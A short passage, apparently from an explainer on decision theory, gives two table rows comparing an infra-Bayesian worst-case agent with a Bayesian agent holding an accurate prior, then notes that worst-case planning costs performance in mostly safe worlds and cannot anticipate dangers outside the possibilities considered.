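| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian with an accurate prior | 0.4 |

An agent that plans for the worst case avoids the damage a bad prior can do, but in mostly safe worlds it does much worse than an agent with a good prior. The researchers also had to tell it that a machine might be a trap. Like Alice before she thought of crazy predictors, it could not have prepared for a danger that was not among the possibilities it considered.
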